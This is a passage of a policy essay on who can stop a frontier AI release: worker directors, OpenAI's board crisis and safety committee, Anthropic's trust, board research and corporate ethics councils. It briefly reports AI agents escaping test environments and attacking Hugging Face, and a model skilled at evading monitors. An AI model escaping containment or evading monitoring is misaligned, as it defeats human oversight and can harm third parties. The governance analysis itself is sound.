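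This is better evidence than most on company governance, because the law decided which companies had worker directors. It counts against the fear that a few staff directors would paralyse an AI lab. But workers with a third of the seats can't outvote the shareholders, which may be why the seats did so little harm. Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found mostly zero or small positive effects, which they explained partly by workers' limited power. Neither work measured whether companies with worker directors make safer products. German supervisory boards also hire executives and approve large transactions, but they don't usually decide whether a product is ready to launch.

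A staff seat would help a lab mainly by giving its board more information. A director elected by employees could read the safety advisers' recommendation, ask why the chief executive had rejected it and tell the other directors what employees were worried about. The 2026 warning about monitoring, which went no further than executives, could also have gone to this director. But the director would have to keep much of this confidential, so colleagues might have to trust someone who couldn't tell them what had happened. The seat would also be of little use for a particular release if the board met only after the launch.

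A vote of all staff on each release would be a worse idea. Most employees could not see the most sensitive results, and those with shares would have a financial stake in the outcome. In 2023 about 95% of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board, so a majority might well approve nearly every launch. That could make it harder for a dissenting tester to object afterwards. Electing one director from the safety researchers would reduce this problem, although they also own shares.

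A staff seat would still leave out everyone who doesn't work at the lab. Worker directors in Germany represent people whose jobs and pay depend on the company. But most of the people a dangerous model might harm are outside the lab, as are the hospitals and security teams that would lose from a needless delay. Coxon similarly wrote that the last stage of the race should not be "launched from a private company's Slack" (a workplace chat program). Giving more employees a vote would not meet his objection.

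## Can a company's board stop a release?

People outside a lab have no vote on its releases, but a board can act on their behalf if it has a legal duty to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their governance partly for this purpose.

To stop a release, directors need the legal power to overrule the chief executive, and they need to learn of the danger before the launch. They also need to keep their seats and a working company after using that power. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal power but knew too little, and they lost control within five days.

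### The removal of Sam Altman

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit company. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. The six directors were Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

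The four votes of Sutskever and the three outside directors were enough to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair on 17 November 2023. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and they gave no examples.

Sutskever testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an earlier deposition, he described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, based largely on screenshots that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had given him. Murati told the court by video that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

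WilmerHale, the law firm the next board hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors themselves did not say they were trying to stop a particular model. The crisis is therefore an imperfect test of whether a board can delay a release, a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive. But a board that cannot fire the chief executive will struggle to enforce a delay the chief executive opposes.

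### What the directors did not know

Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

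In late 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Keach Hagey reports this in her article on Altman's firing, which also describes the unapproved Bing test in India.

Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events, and Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, pointed to WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the cause. Toner lost her board seat in the dispute, so she is hardly neutral. But her point about ChatGPT does not depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI's staff thought of it as a modest preview of existing technology, and executives may not have considered it important enough to tell the board about. If directors hear only about the launches that executives consider important, they will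 miss the ones executives underestimate.

### Why the decision lasted five days

Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the directors had given employees, investors and Microsoft little explanation. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive they appointed that weekend, reportedly said he would leave if they could not document their case. Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff letter. Late on 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

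WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority, but in a hurry, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. Toner said the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had known. Directors who warn the chief executive may lose the vote, but if they warn nobody, they have no allies immediately afterwards.

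A board that only delays a model is more likely to succeed. Few engineers would resign over two more weeks of testing, and the directors could explain their reasons without attacking anyone's character. But later directors learned from the crisis what could happen if an executive refused to obey them. Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in May 2024 that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure for profit, and that governments need to step in.

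### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, the day Toner's podcast interview came out. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors on it, along with Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's role might attract scrutiny so soon after Jan Leike's resignation.

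That September, OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent committee that could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman and Taylor were no longer members. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

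A company can take back a power it has granted itself. The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must serve a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise enough capital, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have objected, but they attached conditions instead.

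The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most important ones:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and has a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.
- The SSC can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model's risk is below the thresholds at which the company's rules would stop it.
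- The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority.

On paper, the board has a veto. Its power to halt a model that has passed the lab's thresholds matters most, because the lab writes them before it knows what the next model will do wrong. The directors' duty to consider only the mission also protects them from the complaint that a delay lost shareholders money. But that duty sets no limit on risk, and a director could sincerely believe that a fast release serves humanity.

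Critics of the restructuring disagreed about these conditions. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to it, called the mission-only duty and the power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because no one had seen it impose its values on the business.

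### Two delays

Weissman's objection looks weaker since Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. Kolter said that the SSC had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that it had delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, quotes the transcript in its September review and counts the testimony in OpenAI's favour.

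Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a board committee can delay an AI release and survive. He was under oath, and the committee still exists. But he had an interest in showing that his committee works, and nobody has published which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what the committee was worried about. It is also unclear why OpenAI's executives didn't resist. They may have accepted the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that barely affected their plans.

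The two delays came before the hardest decisions of 2026. OpenAI has not disclosed what the SSC thought of GPT-6 Astra. When the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026) attributes that decision to concerns among researchers and mentions no role for the board. The committee may have been involved in both decisions without OpenAI announcing it.

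It is also unclear what the SSC knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation.

### How much can a part-time committee find out?

The SSC's chair has better access to information than Toner had. He can sit in on the company's board meetings, and the committee is supposed to hear regularly from the safety and security teams. But the committee still depends mostly on what the company chooses to show it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them check the company's work. Asked in court whether it had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said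 the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

The nonprofit could address this, because the California agreement requires the company to give it, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the SSC has no analysts of its own, OpenAI's directors either haven't asked for them or haven't said publicly that they did.

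The directors' independence is also a problem. Both attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) also lists this condition. OpenAI met it about six weeks before the deadline, but nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October 2026. If the company defied the SSC, the nonprofit could remove the company's directors, but most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

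The same review points to business ties. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A director whose company relies on OpenAI's next model is a poor choice to decide whether to delay it, though none of these ties proves that anyone has put money before safety.

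The second nonprofit-only director is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

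Christiano's appointment on 9 September, six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, gives the SSC a second member who can read a safety evaluation critically. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, the committee should publish a short account of each delay once the model is out. These accounts would tell outsiders a good deal about the committee without revealing much about the technology.

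### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose some of the company's directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. The trustees have no general power over releases.

The trust does this through a special class of shares. These shares at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and its share of the board was to grow to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the chief executive nor the investors can appoint a friendlier trustee. The first five trustees, including Christiano, came mainly from charities and research organisations.

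A trust that elects directors can change a company's direction over several years, but it has little power to stop a launch that is days away. The trustees have a more direct role when they review risk reports on particular models, but Anthropic needs their approval only when it relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' models. Even then, they approve a report that may cover many models, some of which the public is already using. Anthropic could go further and require board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability, as suggested by GovAI, which described such commitments as a relatively small burden.

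In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust more access to information. The trustees can now demand an outside review of a risk report, Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly, according to its log of policy changes. They can also declare that the published version of a report leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. If the report covers a model able to automate AI research, that finding is enough to require an outside review under Anthropic's current policy.

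These powers are useful because the trustees can ask for a second opinion without the chief executive's agreement. But Anthropic gives the outside reviewers the report up to a week after the trust receives it, and asks for their comments within 30 days. It says only that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust see the report. Unless it holds the model back until the review is finished, the trustees could get a damning review of a model that is already on sale.

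### Would the trust act?

Critics have doubted the trust from the start. It named its first director, Jay Kreps, only in May 2024, and he was its only choice for some time, although it could have filled three of the five board seats. It also shrank to three trustees, none of whom had technical expertise in AI. In May 2025 it chose a second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Neither man had made his career in AI safety, though experience running a large company may help a director challenge a chief executive.

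Investors could also take the trust's powers away, because Anthropic included a provision that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible precaution against a trust that goes badly wrong, but the trustees must remember it whenever they consider a decision that would lose investors a lot of money.

The most serious doubt about the trust is that the directors it elects owe duties to Anthropic's shareholders like any other directors, as the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time magazine in 2024. Time concluded that they probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had. That seems too strong, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires the directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of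 people the company affects. A board that delayed a dangerous model after careful discussion would have a good defence in court. Still, Anthropic's directors have to weigh profit against safety, while OpenAI's are barred, at least on paper, from considering profit at all in safety decisions.

There is no public evidence that the LTBT, or a board it helped elect, has delayed a release. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, or they may have agreed with every launch. But nobody outside Anthropic has seen them disagree with the chief executive about a model, so their willingness to do so is publicly untested.

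### What research on directors can tell a lab

Decades of research give little support to the usual remedy for a weak board, which is to add independent directors, people who don't work for the company or do business with it. *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* (Dalton et al., 1998) pooled 54 studies of who sits on boards and found little evidence of a systematic link between the share of outside directors and the company's financial results.

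Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black reached a similar result in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), which followed large American companies over several years. Companies with poor profits tended to add independent directors, but this didn't seem to help them. Simple comparisons between companies can therefore mislead, since poor profits may be the reason a company has an independent board.

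*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, compares companies that had to add outside directors under new US rules after the Enron scandal with companies that already had enough. It also measures how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, for example by how many financial analysts followed it and how much their forecasts differed. Companies that added outsiders did better where information was easy to get and worse where it was hard to get.

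AI labs are among the hardest companies for an outsider to understand, because the most important facts are in unpublished test results and specialists disagree about what those results mean. If the finding applies to AI labs, adding distinguished outsiders to a lab's board without giving them staff and raw data could make the board worse. However, the economists measured financial performance, and a board could make a company safer without improving its finances.

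A lab might instead look for directors who are experts, but evidence from banks suggests caution. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) examines the independent directors of US banks before and during the crisis of 2007–2008. Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk, by both accounting and stock-market measures, and performed slightly better. During the crisis, they performed much worse.

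The researchers tested whether powerful chief executives explained the result and found that they did not, which makes it less likely that reckless executives had picked experts who would approve anything. More likely, the experts understood the risks and supported taking them because shareholders stood to gain if they paid off. Banks that already favored risk may also have recruited more financiers.

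The study seems to contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who counted directors' banking experience as part of strong risk management, but they combined it with other factors, such as a powerful risk officer. Expertise probably helps directors pursue whatever goals they have. If a lab recruits an expert machine learning researcher who believes in moving fast, its board will be more confident about moving fast.

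### The duty to find out

American courts rarely second-guess a board's business decisions, but they expect directors to keep themselves informed. Under Delaware's Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or if they ignore its reports. Such claims seldom get past the first stage of a lawsuit, though two that did involved products that killed people.

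Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but according to the shareholder who sued, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings to it. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals and passed government inspections. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that having rules for staff did not excuse the board from making its own effort to monitor the one risk that could destroy the company.

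Boeing's shareholders made a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. In 2021 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors proceed. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsman for staff concerns.

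Neither case went to trial, so the courts assumed the shareholders' allegations were true without deciding whether they were. But the standard applies fairly directly to AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and the risk of dangerous model behaviour is as central to their business as the risk of listeria was to Blue Bell's. Altman may have told the board too little, as Toner complained, but under this standard the directors themselves have to set up a channel that keeps them informed even when the chief executive would rather they didn't know.

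Directors who receive a worrying report, discuss it honestly and approve the launch anyway have probably met their legal duty. Shareholders enforce that duty by suing, usually after a disaster has lost the company money, and any damages go to the company, not to the victims. California's compulsory quarterly updates on staff reports give boards some minimum information, but a model like Astra can go from first warning to release in four weeks, so it could be released before the board's next update.

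### Which decisions suit a board?

Directors are well placed to set the rules before anyone has a launch date. They can decide what evidence the company needs, who appoints its safety officer and how an objection reaches the board. They can do this over several meetings with outside advice, so it matters little that they are part-time. OpenAI said in 2024 that the SSC would approve the company's framework for judging launches, yet the framework still had no safeguards for a Critical model when Astra arrived. The committee had more than a year to close that gap, so it is easier to blame for the gap than for the release, where its role is unknown.

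A board can also protect people who disagree with the executives, since it is the only body inside the company that is meant to be independent of the chief executive. Anthropic's policy requires that at least one board member receive any report of a violation that concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's SSC faces a more difficult case. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter about their dismissals to it, among others, because it has "oversight responsibility for safety". The committee could review the evidence confidentially and tell staff whether the company had punished the three for doing their jobs. Requiring a director to review the reasons before the company dismisses any safety researcher would protect staff more, though it would delay the dismissal of a careless one.

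A board is also well suited to settling disputes that have already reached the top of the company. If the safety officer opposes a release and the product chief supports it, the directors can, without repeating the tests, ask each of them what would change their mind, what would happen if they were wrong and who would suffer. NASA's administrator did much the same with his two objectors in 2006. Judgments about acceptable risk are partly moral, and directors with a duty to the public have a better claim to make them than either executive does.

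Boards are much worse at judging technical evidence in a hurry. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it was a Critical model. A director with another job could hardly have worked out in that time whether the model's skill at evading monitors mattered more than its good behaviour elsewhere. Most people in that position would read the executives' summary and agree with it. It would be better to do as Kolter described and ask for more data while the release waits. If the committee needs two weeks to understand a model, the company should send it the results two weeks before the launch, and directors should refuse to decide if they receive them only two days before.

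## What have ethics councils achieved?

Some companies appoint an ethics council to help directors with the moral side of deciding which risks are acceptable. The council advises on the company's values, its products and how customers use them. Most members are professors, lawyers, doctors or campaigners with other jobs. They discuss what the company should build and whom it should sell to but, unlike outside reviewers, don't usually test models. Nearly all councils can only advise, and the company can usually abolish them at any time.

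### Choices in designing a council

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses five choices a company has to make: the council's responsibilities, legal form, members, decision rules and resources.

A council could advise the directors, oversee releases, help to assess risks, check how well the company manages them, interpret its ethics principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. These jobs need different people, since a philosopher who is good at deciding whether a product breaks a promise to "be socially beneficial" may be bad at judging whether a lab's monitoring works. Other teams might also assess risks less carefully if they think the council is doing it for them, as bank managers may have done once they had a chief risk officer.

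A council's legal form largely determines how independent it can be. An internal council consists of employees, who hear about plans early and know whom to ask. But senior managers can disband it, and members may fear that objecting will hurt their careers. An external council can be a separate organisation with a contract that makes its decisions binding. Even then, the company can ignore a decision, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a strong commitment.

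One recommendation is that a company should be able to remove council members only for special reasons, such as breaking the council's code of conduct, and never for their decisions. None of the external councils reviewed seemed to require full-time work, and one held two official meetings a year.

In an emergency, a council's decision rules can determine whether it has a say. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on Facebook and Instagram posts, must normally give its members eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after its first public warning about it, so a council that met every quarter could easily have missed the whole episode, and one that only the company could convene might never have discussed it.

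Finally, a council needs money and information. A company that pays the council directly can use the next payment as leverage, which is why Meta funds its board several years ahead through a trust. A company can also withhold documents or hide an important page in a long document, so members need other sources, such as a few employees they trust.

Schuett and colleagues treat a council as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work others already do. They didn't measure whether any design reduces harm, and too few councils have existed to measure this, but the cases can still show which choices mattered.

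### Google's nine days

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to consider hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. According to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*, Google wanted to "see what agenda they want to set". Google did not promise the members access to unreleased products or a response to their advice.

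By 1 April, nearly a thousand Google employees, academics and others in the industry had signed a letter against the membership of Google's AI ethics council, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). They objected above all to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google ended the council, which had never met.

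We can learn quite a lot about appointments from this case, but nothing about how Google would have treated the council's advice. People will accept moral advice from a panel only if they think its members have some claim to give it. One could defend James's appointment by arguing that a council without conservatives would represent the public less well. But Google had chosen all the members itself and had no fair procedure to point to when people complained. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate committee should usually choose the first members, which would at least have given Google a better answer to the complaints.

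### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of body cameras to American police. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Staff from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did research and drafted reports for the board.

In 2019 Axon's AI ethics board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out. Members also believed they had influenced Axon's decision to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022).

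Axon told its ethics board in 2021 that it wanted to put Tasers on drones. The members spent about a year on a proposal for a small pilot, in which police would use the drone only when they might otherwise fire a gun. They commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers change how often police use force, and it found mixed evidence (Policing Project, *Project ION Key Takeaways*). In May 2022 they voted 8–4 against the pilot. Most members doubted that police departments would enforce their own rules or that Axon could properly vet drone operators (Policing Project, 2023). Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, the board also proposed safeguards, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that police first get permission from legislators.

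On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, with AI surveillance to activate them. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use. Barry Friedman, its former chair, told The Markup that he had begged Smith to consult the board first, as the board's operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Smith defended the announcement by saying the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). On 6 June nine of the 12 members announced their resignation, and Axon halted the project.

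Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had supported it, and the resignations were not just a protest by its opponents. In their statement, the nine acknowledged that Axon had rejected their advice before and was entitled to do so, but this time it had announced a much more intrusive product without consulting them.

Axon paused work on the Taser drone within days of the resignations, which it had not done after the vote. Axon had benefited from the members' good reputations and lost that benefit when they left, but they could resign only once. In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by an Axon executive vice-president, to advise on a limited number of products a year. A year later The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the new council, and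 the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website. By then Axon had bought a company that made drones for military and police use. It had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the idea.

Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025 about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that compare faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. The officers don't learn of any matches during their shift. Smith called the trial early field research and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. Friedman wanted Axon to publish the tests behind that claim. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), the researcher Kate Robertson called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had observed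 in Canada.

Axon's change of course may have been consistent with its old board's advice. The board had advised against facial recognition partly because it didn't work well enough, and that reason gets weaker as the technology improves. But the people who could have judged whether it had improved enough, and told the public, no longer worked with Axon.

### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health business in 2016. It expected people to worry about a Google company handling hospital data, so it appointed nine independent reviewers with unusually strong rights. They could see anything except confidential patient data, signed no confidentiality agreements and had a budget to hire their own experts. Their chair, the former British MP Julian Huppert, writes in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that their only real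 duty was to publish an annual report, which DeepMind couldn't edit.

The reviewers used this freedom to hire a security firm to examine Streams, an app that warned hospital staff of sudden kidney damage. The firm checked everything from the code to the physical security of the data centre, and the reviewers published its report in full, including the few minor failings it found. Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow a similar review. The business replied that there was no need because it knew its software was secure.

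Critics also complained that DeepMind's contract to process patient data for the Royal Free Hospital in London was illegal. The reviewers commissioned their own legal opinion, at DeepMind's expense, and intended to publish it whatever its conclusion. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. Huppert says the UK's data protection regulator later reached the same view but found serious failings at the hospital.

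In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out 12 principles for the company, including reasonable profits from public hospitals and a culture in which staff could raise concerns without fear. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by these principles. The panel also told DeepMind to be more open about how it made money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'* (2018). Huppert, who chaired the panel, believes it improved the company's clinical evidence and its work with patients, but calls the overall result "a mixed bag". He is not a neutral judge of his own panel, but he would probably have described the result more favourably if he had wanted to boast.

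The panel ended after two and a half years, when Google took over DeepMind's applied health work. Huppert blames the reorganisation. Techzine, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the reviewers and DeepMind had also disagreed about access to information, the force of the panel's recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. After the split, neither part of the business kept a comparable panel.

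Huppert also found a drawback to the reviewers' freedom to publish. They could inspect the code of a kidney app, but because they had signed no confidentiality agreements, DeepMind couldn't tell them about the plans at Alphabet, Google's parent company, that mattered most to their own future. This problem would be harder for an AI lab, which can't show detailed results on hacking or biological weapons to people who are free to publish them. The lab could ask reviewers to keep the details secret while guaranteeing their right to publish a conclusion, including "we advised against this".

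### Microsoft's committee and Meta's board

Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics, known as Aether, began work in 2017 and advises the company's leadership. Eric Horvitz, who helped found it, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's recommendations and had written limits on use into other contracts. In 2019 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had refused to supply facial recognition for police cars and body cameras in California because it had concluded that the system would lead police to stop innocent women and minorities too often.

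Microsoft has since created a separate office to review what it calls sensitive uses of AI, meaning those that could affect a person's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Staff must report any such project. This requirement makes review much harder to skip than it was at Axon, where the board depended on the chief executive to remember, or choose, to consult it.

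But most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from Microsoft, which publishes selected examples rather than a full list of cases and outcomes. They can't tell how often executives rejected the advice, or how many of the lost sales the company would have refused anyway.

An internal committee can also support a release. Schuett and colleagues report that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind made the predictions freely available, and biologists worldwide now use them. A council that counts only the products it stopped will undervalue this kind of advice.

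Meta's Oversight Board is the only council in Schuett and colleagues' survey whose decisions bind the company. It can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post. In 2023 it had 22 part-time members, reportedly on six-figure salaries, and a budget of $20 million a year. In 2021 it upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that Meta's rules did not allow indefinite suspensions. Meta then set the suspension at two years.

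The board's decisions on individual posts and accounts bind Meta, but on general policy it can only make recommendations, to which Meta must respond. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board had no power to reverse these changes, but that April it criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing nothing about any earlier study of their effects on human rights.

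Meta gave its Oversight Board power over decisions that each matter little to the company and are easy to undo. A lab that let a council decide whether to release its best model would give up far more, and a decision to publish the weights could not be undone. Meta's board shows that a company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions, but it is weak evidence that an AI lab would do so for a release.

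### OpenAI's newer councils

In October 2025 OpenAI formed a council of eight experts in fields such as psychology and psychiatry to advise on healthy relationships between people and its products. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promises regular meetings but says the company remains responsible for its decisions. It does not mention any right for members to see test results, demand documents or publish their advice. The page later listed six members and did not explain why the other two were missing.

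OpenAI had already consulted some of these experts informally about parental controls for ChatGPT. It says they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to word the message telling parents their child may be in distress. This influence was modest, and OpenAI is the only source for it, but it came early enough to affect the product.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council reportedly warned unanimously against the plan. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would gain access to the erotica. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide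 coach". OpenAI continued with the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which retells the Wall Street Journal's report. At one point, OpenAI's age check misclassified about 12% of under-age users as adults.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely. It said that it wanted to concentrate on other products, that internal concerns and technical difficulties had also played a role, and that the feature was still coming. The age check's 12% error rate supported the council's warning about children. Whether the council caused the delay is less clear, since an error rate that high would also worry a company without an ethics council. My guess is that the warning helped, because staff with the same concerns could point to it, but OpenAI has not credited the council.

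In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group meant to bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with its teams (Coulton, 2025). Eight months later Astra presented the kind of problem such people understand, and the council may have supplied some of the expert assessments behind OpenAI's warning. But there seems to be no public list of its members, description of what they are allowed to see, or record of their advice.

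Even less is known about the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and two colleagues, all well-informed insiders, evidently thought it worth including among the recipients of their letter about their dismissals. Its powers, its access and any advice it has given appear to be unpublished, so it can't yet count as evidence for or against ethics councils.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a narrower advisory group. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the group's members will guide how the company reviews and communicates mathematical results, after an internal model solved more than 100 long-standing problems. Mathematicians can reasonably expect a say in how a company announces results in their field, but whether the company should release the model is a separate question.

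### Why advice arrives late

Ethics staff inside technology companies have similar trouble getting heard. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at such companies for *Owning Ethics* (2019) and found that they had to work within three common beliefs: that talented engineers can sort out ethical problems themselves, that technology can solve most of them, and that a company can only do what the market allows. A checklist or a tool for measuring bias fits these beliefs well, but advice not to sell a profitable product fits none of them.

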